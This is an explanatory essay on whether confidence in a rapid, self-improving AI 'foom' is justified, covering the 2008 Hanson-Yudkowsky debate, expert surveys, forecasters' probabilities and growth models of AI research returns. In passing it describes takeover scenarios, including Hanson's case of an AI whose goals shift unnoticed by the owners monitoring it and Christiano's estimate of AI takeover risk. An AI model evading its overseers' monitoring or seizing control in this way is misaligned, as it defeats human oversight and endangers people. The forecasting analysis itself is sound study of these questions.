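# Overconfidence about rapid AI self-improvement ("foom") and what calibration training can correct

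## What belief in "foom" claims, and what overconfidence means

"Foom" is an informal name for a sudden jump in the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) that improves itself. In the original sense, from 2008, the jump takes weeks or even hours and leaves one system far ahead of humanity and every other machine. Some futurists think such a jump is likely, or expect a slower version that takes months or a few years. Their critics call them overconfident, meaning that they hold the belief more firmly than their arguments justify. That charge is hard to judge because people use "foom" for several claims, and psychologists use "overconfidence" for several errors.

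### Good's argument and the 2008 debate

The argument for foom is much older than the word. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was in favour of building the machine, and opened the paper's summary with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

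In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the central step in the argument for foom. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. People designed the first machine, so the new one must surpass it, and the same reasoning then applies to the new one. Chalmers made an exception for what he called "defeaters", meaning a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention that keeps machines from doing what they are able to do. Even without defeaters, the argument establishes only that each machine will be more intelligent than the last. It leaves open how large each step is and how long each one takes.

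Researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is recursive self-improvement that speeds up and takes AI far past human ability. "Takeoff" means the period from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. Writers call a short takeoff "hard" or "fast" and a long one "soft" or "slow."

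The word "foom" imitates the sound of something going up all at once. It spread through a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had argued for years that self-improving AI would be dangerous. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's post "AI Go Foom" summarised Yudkowsky's view that a single computer might go within days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky adopted the word. On 1 December he wrote that he expected "a fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He expected the resulting AI to quickly deliver technologies that would take humans decades to develop.

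Yudkowsky remarked that most people who rejected this scenario rejected the "fast" part, whereas Hanson rejected the "local" part. Hanson thought that past economic transitions gave reason to watch for another within the next century, which would take a few years and after which the world economy would grow hundreds of times faster. But he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind.

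### Five claims under one name

Two people who both expected enormous change could still disagree sharply about foom, so it helps to separate the claims it involves. Believing in foom fully means accepting at least five claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

*Self-improvement is possible.* This claim is already true in the broad sense of "recursive self-improvement" that the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. His examples include AI that found better methods for training neural networks and AI that helps write the code of new AI systems. Other writers use the term more narrowly. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the usage from Good onwards and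 quotes Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who in June 2026 reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," they wrote. That same month Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity rises at a compounding rate.

*The improvement speeds up.* For progress to keep accelerating, each round of improvement has to make the next one quicker or larger, even though the easy discoveries are made first. AI can help a great deal with research without causing this kind of runaway. For example, a tool that doubles the pace of research once and then stops improving leaves progress twice as fast but no longer accelerating. In economists' growth models, the outcome depends on how much better researchers become and how much harder new ideas are to find.

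*It takes weeks, not years.* Definitions of foom differ most on speed. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the classic scenario as a small team with very little computing power whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or "maybe months". Under Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, which Cunningham also records, a takeoff is fast if world output doubles within a single year before it has ever doubled within four. Someone could correctly predict a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense and still be wrong about Yudkowsky's. Ten days after giving his definition, Yudkowsky relaxed this time limit somewhat, writing that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly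 unheard-of".

*It happens inside one project.* This was the claim Hanson mainly disputed. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its few most basic design features, from its content, the many small modular pieces it accumulates. If AI improves mainly through content, and developers share standards and content, the whole industry may grow very quickly while no single project gets far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need many deep architectural insights in quick succession. Hanson reckoned that even twenty of them, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply it by only about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture.

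*It happens soon.* When takeoff starts is a separate question from how fast it goes. Someone can expect a fast takeoff in the distant future or a slow one that starts next year. Chalmers separated the two questions by giving each premise its own time frame. He put human-level AI within centuries and superhuman AI within decades of that, though he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps and noted that some people would say days.

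An invented forecaster, Ana, illustrates how much the probabilities can differ. The middle column shows her probability for each claim, given that the claims above it are true. The last column shows the running product of these figures.

| Claim | If the claims above hold | Together with the claims above |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the research that produces better AI | 90% | 90% |
| The improvement speeds up | 50% | 45% |
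| It takes weeks, not years | 11% | 5% |
| It happens inside one project | 60% | 3% |
| It happens within ten years | 33% | 1% |

Ana is 90% sure that AI can improve AI and 5% sure that the process will take weeks, and these beliefs are consistent. She also gives a 40% chance to an acceleration that takes longer than weeks, so her 5% doesn't mean she expects little to happen. If she learned for certain that AI can do the research, but learned nothing new about speed, her estimate for a takeoff of weeks would rise only from 5% to about 5.5%.

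Multiplying probabilities this way can also mislead in the sceptic's favour. Each figure in the middle column has to assume the earlier claims are true, which people find hard to do. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, its rivals would have only weeks to catch up, so a single winner ought to be more likely than in a slow takeoff. A sceptic who forgets this and multiplies five figures as though the claims were independent will get too small a product.

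### Credence, calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

The percentages in Ana's table are credences. A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. It need not be exact, and Chalmers put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives claims a 90% probability, about 90% of them come true, and when the person gives claims 5%, about 5% do. Overconfidence is poor calibration in which the stated probabilities are more extreme, or the stated ranges narrower, than the results justify.

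Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" more loosely. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy sorted the research into three kinds, using a school quiz as the running example.

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes that she got five of ten questions right when she got three.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
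- Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range that the person is 90% sure contains it. The ranges that people give contain the right answer less than half the time.

These errors do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores yet believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy argue that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's, so their guesses about both move towards what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about others move further. Overprecision is more persistent. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but they do not reverse it in the studies that Moore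 and Healy review.

Critics who call belief in foom overconfident are accusing believers of overprecision, which means being too sure that their estimates are accurate. Someone who is 90% sure that takeoff will last between a day and three months leaves only 10% for every other possibility, including a ten-year takeoff and no takeoff at all, and critics say nobody knows enough to do that. Hanson also asked what Yudkowsky knew "that the rest of us don't", which is closer to an accusation of overplacement, or overrating oneself relative to others. But a person could understand AI better than anyone alive and still give too narrow a range. When a question has only two answers, as in "will there be a foom?", overprecision is hard to distinguish from overestimation. Moore and Healy make this point about two-option quiz questions, where being too sure of an answer means overrating both one's performance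 and the precision of one's knowledge.

### What a wrong forecast shows

People usually diagnose overconfidence after a failure, and the online chapter *Overconfidence* remarks that hardly anyone has assessed the confidence beforehand. Irving John Good judged it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Nobody did, but "more probable than not" fits any figure above 50%. If Good meant 55%, he gave a 45% chance to what happened, and the miss is almost no evidence about his calibration.

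A miss at 95% is more informative. A calibrated forecaster misses about one in twenty such forecasts, while a forecaster whose "95%" claims come true only 60% of the time misses eight in twenty. A miss is therefore eight times as likely from the second forecaster as from the first. That makes it evidence of overconfidence, but well short of proof, because calibrated forecasters sometimes miss too.

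Proving, or nearly proving, that someone is overconfident takes many forecasts. A calibrated forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten independent claims would see five or more fail only about once in 600 attempts. But forecasts about AI often aren't independent. One mistaken idea about how the technology develops can make all ten wrong, in which case the ten failures may be little more evidence of overconfidence than a single failure.

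The same test applies to people who think foom is nearly impossible. Giving a claim 1% means giving its denial 99%, and a person can be overconfident in the denial too. Suppose a sceptic gives foom a one in a million chance, and gives the same chance to each of a hundred independent events. If just one of those events happened, a calibrated forecaster would have had about one chance in 10,000 of such a result. Some tiny probabilities are sound, such as the chance of winning a lottery, because the tickets can be counted, but nobody can count the ways AI might develop.

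A detailed story deserves a lower probability than any of its parts, so Ana's 1% for all five claims together may be reasonable. Giving 1% to the single claim that self-improvement will speed up would need far more support. A sceptic may have good reasons to doubt a one-week takeoff in a single laboratory. But if those reasons alone make the sceptic nearly certain that there will be no takeoff over several years across a whole industry, the sceptic's range is too narrow, which is the same mistake critics say believers make.

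## How confident people are in a fast takeoff

To show that believers in foom are overconfident, a critic must know how confident they are, and the best-known statements give little indication. In December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that "we are likely to see" a fast, local jump at some point in the development of AI, but he gave no probability or date. "Likely", like Good's "more probable than not", could mean a wide range of probabilities.

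In a 2023 essay on fears about AI, Hanson put the probability of foom at "much less than one percent", but his scenario had more steps than Yudkowsky's. In it, an AI finds a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method, and the method works on a wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. The AI becomes an agent pursuing goals, its goals change radically as it grows, and the owners who test and monitor it fail to notice. Someone who gave each of these five steps a 30% chance, assuming the steps before it, would give the whole scenario a probability of about a quarter of one percent. Hanson's number is therefore compatible with a sizeable probability of very fast self-improvement, and it does not directly contradict Yudkowsky's "likely".

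### What surveys have asked

Surveys ask many people the same question, which makes the answers easier to compare. Their best-known results are more about when powerful AI will arrive than how fast it will improve afterwards. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about both. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years, a range that includes both a one-week gap and a 25-year gap.

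Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, the date was 2116, 69 years later. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this discrepancy as an effect of wording.

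AI Impacts has also asked researchers whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. That question combines a claim about a feedback loop with a claim about its speed, so a person who accepts the loop but doubts the speed can't answer it clearly. The group's 2024 survey covered both the speed of progress and its dates. The word "sooner" in the title of its paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, refers to the dates.

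People's views on policy are even weaker evidence of how likely they think a fast takeoff is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour that because they see a 5% chance of disaster.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds.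 At least 14 researchers therefore doubted an explosion without clearly dismissing self-improvement.

A count of doubts doesn't measure how likely researchers think an intelligence explosion is, since someone who worries about a shortage of computing power may still think one is likely. The sample also leans towards people who had thought about the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts and recommendations. They deliberately included contrarians. They defined an intelligence explosion for their interviewees as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. This definition has no time limit, so an explosion lasting ten years would qualify.

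The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger and more regular exercise called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who earned top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In late 2025 the institute designed questions around the idea that AI-driven research might lead to an explosion of capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the forecasts, which cover a hard programming test, the hiring of junior staff, company valuations and data centres. The experts' median forecasts were 92 gigawatts of very large data centres by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and even odds that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each have reached a valuation of $10 billion.

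An intelligence explosion might well raise both figures, but so might an investment bubble, which is how some panellists explained the valuations and data centre construction. People could therefore agree on all these forecasts and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a highly skilled professional on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming by 2039. Together, these figures imply a roughly 20% chance by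 2039 and 40% by 2050, so quoting the 2050 median alone makes the panel sound more confident than it was.

The experts also gave, on average, an 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans. That forecast is about the size of the impact, and a slow takeoff could have effects as large as a fast one. One way to isolate speed is to ask forecasters what would follow if some earlier event had already happened. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute did this by asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. With only 18 participants, the study was more a trial of the method than a measure of expert opinion.

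### Public forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response.

In an interview, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Someone who accepted the one-third estimate, but thought there was a 40% chance that developers would slow down enough to prevent superintelligence that year, would put its overall chance at only 20%.

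Christiano's forecast has changed mostly in its timing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that, apart from the dates, the world Christiano describes is very close to one he might have described in 2016.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, come closest to giving probabilities for the same claim. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they discussed a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes AI research more efficient so quickly that progress takes off without more computing power. Erdil's rough illustration was ten years of progress in six months. He said this was "maybe" 10–20% likely over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely.

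Patel's written introduction gives Erdil's figure as around 20% before 2029. This uses the top of Erdil's range and a deadline about eleven months earlier than his, so it makes him sound somewhat more confident than he was. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is consistent with treating an explosion within three years as a serious possibility.

The explosion in these forecasts requires AI to automate AI research and progress to then accelerate enormously, so the forecasts depend on both when automation happens and how fast progress is afterwards. Kokotajlo thought full automation was slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, with 2028 and 2029 as alternatives, and separately thought that a large acceleration would probably follow. Two people could each give a 20% chance to an explosion within three years but disagree about both steps. One might give automation a 25%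 chance and an explosion, if automation happened, an 80% chance, while the other gives automation 80% and the explosion 25%. If AI then automated the research, and they learned nothing else, the first person's credence would jump to 80% and the second's would rise only to 25%.

Other forecasts are only about automation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo and his colleagues all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

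Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Within a few months, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He expected it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

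Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, imagined a single year with as much progress as there was between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-6 from 2026, so that is roughly six times the earlier pace. Erdil's illustration amounts to twenty times the normal pace. Ten years of progress in two weeks, which is closer to foom in the 2008 sense, would be 260 times the normal pace. Someone can therefore assign a high probability to Patel's kind of acceleration without assigning a high probability to foom.

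Sceptics have mostly avoided giving probabilities too. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) calculated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added, "I could be wrong." To turn his estimate into a probability, one would also need to know how uncertain he is about the measurements behind it. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, described himself as agnostic.

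Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with sceptics about the speed and scale of AI-driven change but knows of no conclusive argument for their side. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers might be right. He thinks the sceptical arguments show at most that change will be slower and more uneven than believers expect, and that even the strongest give no reason to doubt its direction.

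The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi sounds much surer. She calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless", arguing that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a smarter one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument proves too much. "Baseless" is also hard to translate into a probability, because a person can think that nobody has given a good reason to call something likely and still give it a 20% chance.

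### A survey question with three readings

Even a percentage can mislead if readers do not know what it is a percentage of. LEAP's first report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the panel had answered a different question. A blogger who writes as titotal then set out three questions that the report had run together:

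- How probable is rapid progress? The main text described the answers this way.
- How probable is it that panellists will choose "rapid" in 2030? A footnote described the question this way.
- What percentage of panellists will choose "rapid" in 2030? This was the question the institute had asked.

A careful forecaster would give different probabilities for rapid progress happening and for the panel saying that it happened. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to announce it wrongly 20% of the time if it does not. Her probability that the panel will say "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%.

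Suppose she expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer for the percentage is the average of the two cases weighted by their probabilities, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If it scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the figure for the more likely case.

By the same arithmetic, a forecaster with those expectations about the panel who answered 23% to the question as asked would have a credence of only about 5% in rapid progress. If she misread the question and gave her own credence, that credence would be 23%. At least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread it. titotal suspects that many others did too, because the question ran to three and a half pages of scenarios with no reminder at the end of what forecasters were supposed to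 estimate.

Panellists had to choose which of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid, would best match the world. Even the slow one included robots in some homes that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so anyone who expected less progress than that had no suitable option.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a panellist who will always call progress "rapid" can still usefully predict what his peers will say. He also objected that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

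titotal's remedy was to ask people directly for their credence in each scenario and then add questions about the panel that the institute can score. The AGI question from 2026 keeps the indirect form, so its 80% is a forecast of what a majority of panellists will say. The detailed definition of AGI may keep that figure closer to the panel's own beliefs, but a forecaster who expects the panel to declare AGI too early should still answer with a number higher than her credence.

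### What the disagreement shows

Suppose two informed people with the same evidence assign probabilities of 5% and 90% to the same claim. Whatever probability the evidence supports, at least one of them is off by 42.5 points or more, which is half the gap between their estimates. Both could be far off, and the gap alone does not show who is further off.

Two people's differing probabilities show that at least one of them is wrong only if both mean the same thing. Yudkowsky's "likely" and Hanson's "much less than one percent" don't meet that condition, but Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates come much closer. If Erdil's credence is 20% and Kokotajlo's is just over 50%, at least one of them is 15 points or more from the probability the evidence supports. Patel notes that they agreed their probabilities were not hugely different, and if the evidence supported 35%, neither would be badly wrong.

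Several of the people who changed their forecasts in November 2026 did so after the same METR assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be. Mowshowitz thought many of these people were only catching up with evidence that should have changed their views months earlier.

Knowing where someone works doesn't help much either, because people could be reacting to their surroundings as much as to the evidence. Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One researcher who had left such a company attributed the difference largely to having watched from the inside as earlier objections failed. That would be a reason to trust insiders, but people who are already convinced also tend to join these companies, and the companies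 have investors to impress. Academics face pressure too. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Outcomes help show whether forecasters are overconfident, though a single one usually helps only a little. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts in a 2025 LEAP survey gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one in 2026. That outcome was 2.7 times as probable under the 81% forecast as under the 30% forecast, which favours the more confident group. But events with a 30% chance happen too often for this one to show that the other group was overconfident.

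## What the theory of self-improvement supports

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what would happen once AI does AI research on a fixed supply of computer chips. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists have modelled the same problem in other industries for decades, and several researchers have recently applied their models to AI. The equations are the most exact form of the case for acceleration, and they also show how much of it depends on a few numbers that nobody knows well.

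### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Five years after the blog debate, Yudkowsky restated his case in terms of investment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). An AI can use its intelligence to get more or faster hardware, or to find better algorithms, and so become more intelligent. Yudkowsky called this gain the return on "cognitive reinvestment". An explosion requires each round of gains to be more than enough to produce the next.

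He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if the average is below one. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return can produce a manageable experiment or a disaster, depending on how long each round takes.

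Yudkowsky said he did not mean this as an argument by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. He used it to separate three outcomes for AI:

- In a "fizzle", each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work, and millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one.
- In a "combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up smoothly. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
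- In an "explosion", one AI rewrites its software or acquires more hardware within a short time, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

He argued for the explosion on the grounds that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each gain in the intelligence of early humans. He also pointed out that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger brains or faster neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent. The second argument supports his case better, because human history has lacked this feedback loop and past rates of human progress are therefore a poor guide to the fastest rate possible.

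The theory leaves the size of the return on self-improvement open, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Nobody understood thinking that well, and Yudkowsky wrote that people probably shouldn't expect precise calculations about AI. He hoped only to learn whether a self-improving AI would pass the threshold at all. Such an argument is a good reason to take an explosion seriously, but it gives little support for being 90% sure that one will happen.

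### A model with one number

The returns parameter, r, puts a number on Yudkowsky's question. Let S be the quality of AI software and R the total research effort so far. Quality here means how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, so software that lets the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers has doubled in quality. In suitable units, the model is

S = R^r

If r is 2, doubling the total effort doubles the software twice, a fourfold gain. If r is 0.5, the total effort has to double twice to double the software once.

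Now suppose that AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. Research effort then accumulates at a rate proportional to the quality of the software:

dR/dt = k × S = k × R^r

Here k is a constant that sets the initial pace. Doubling the total effort from 100 units to 200 takes 100 units of work, and doubling it again to 400 takes 200 units, twice as much. But at each stage of the second doubling, the software is 2^r times as good as it was at the same stage of the first, so the work goes 2^r times as fast. When r is 1, twice the work at twice the speed takes the same time, and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the speed increases more than the work does, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

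Doubling the software, S, requires multiplying total effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make S about a thousand times larger.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings | Time until S becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
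| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years | 260 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 30 months | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | 6 months | 27 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | 9 days | 10 months |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. At r = 1.2, they are 3 months, 2.7 months, 2.4 months and so on, adding up to about 27 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Such a model is useful because it may fit well for a while before other factors dominate.

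Passing the threshold makes only a modest difference at first. The first thousandfold gain takes 30 months at r = 1 and 19 months at r = 1.2. The difference becomes large in the second thousandfold gain, but by then the software is far outside the range in which anyone has measured r. The speed-ups that AI companies already report do not show whether r is above 1, because AI can make research faster either way.

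### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the years when humans did the research, by comparing how fast AI software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of effort, r was 1.4. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates r at 1 to 4 across several areas of AI. That entire range is at or above the threshold, so taken alone it makes a strong case for acceleration.

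A few months later Davidson and a new co-author settled on a lower figure. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they considered the best data available, and adjusted it five times:

- More efficient training also produces more capable models, which they counted as doubling r, to 2.8.
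- Developers also improve models after the main training, through fine-tuning and better prompting. This raised r to about 4.
- In the past, researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and in a software-only explosion they would not. This lowered r to about 3.
- Each new scale of hardware has also offered fresh, easy discoveries, which would stop if the hardware stopped growing. This lowered r to 1.7.
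- Returns will probably get worse as the software matures, which brought r down to 1.2.

Each adjustment has a reason, but its size is partly a guess. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With everything else unchanged, using 1.7 would have made their final estimate about 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold, and using 2.5 would have made it about 1.5.

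They gave r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of a median of 1.2, and spread the probability evenly on a log scale. That puts 58% of the probability above 1, which they round to 60%. Their probability that progress would accelerate follows directly from the median and width they chose. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

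Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists these figures alongside others. One comes from a paper on computer chess by Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), and two come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Source | Area of AI | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1–4 |
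| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimates also overlap in their sources. Davidson and Houlden's figure and Tadepalli's both draw on the finding that the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition test halved about every nine months, so both are less reliable if that finding is wrong or irrelevant to modern systems. Ho and Whitfill conclude that an explosion is at least hard to rule out, but warn that the available measures of research effort and software progress are very imperfect.

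### How a narrow range produces near-certainty

Two people can agree on the best estimate of r and still assign very different probabilities to acceleration. Suppose, for illustration, that both think r is as likely to be above 1.2 as below it, and that their uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a log scale).

The first person's 90% range for r extends a factor of three either way, from 0.4 to 3.6. Her probability that r is above 1 is about 61%. The second person is much surer of r and gives its natural logarithm a standard deviation of only 0.1. His 90% range is 1.02 to 1.41, and his probability that r is above 1 is about 97%.

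The second person has the same median as the first and no extra argument for an explosion. His narrower range alone turns a mild lean into near-certainty. This is overprecision, and it is easy to miss because he would probably state only the 97%, from which a listener might assume he has a strong case.

A sceptic can do the same thing. If they take the chess estimate of 0.83 as the median and use the same narrow spread, they will give acceleration a probability of 3%, compared with 39% using the wide spread. Switching between the two medians therefore moves the probability between 39% and 61% with the wide spread, and between 3% and 97% with the narrow one.

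The published estimates don't justify a range as narrow as 1.02 to 1.41. One judgement about an adjustment moved Davidson and Houlden's figure by more than the width of that range, and no one has yet measured r with AI doing the research on a fixed supply of chips. If the simple model is right, these estimates support a credence in acceleration of about a half, but it is also uncertain whether the model is right.

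### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Researchers have to test ideas about AI, which takes computing power. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays fixed, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. But better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and make fewer mistakes.

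Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than harder-to-find ideas slow it down, as in the simple model. When it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as software gets better, to the point where a fixed team of humans could cause one without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

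One attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. The size of that response gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power replace each other easily.

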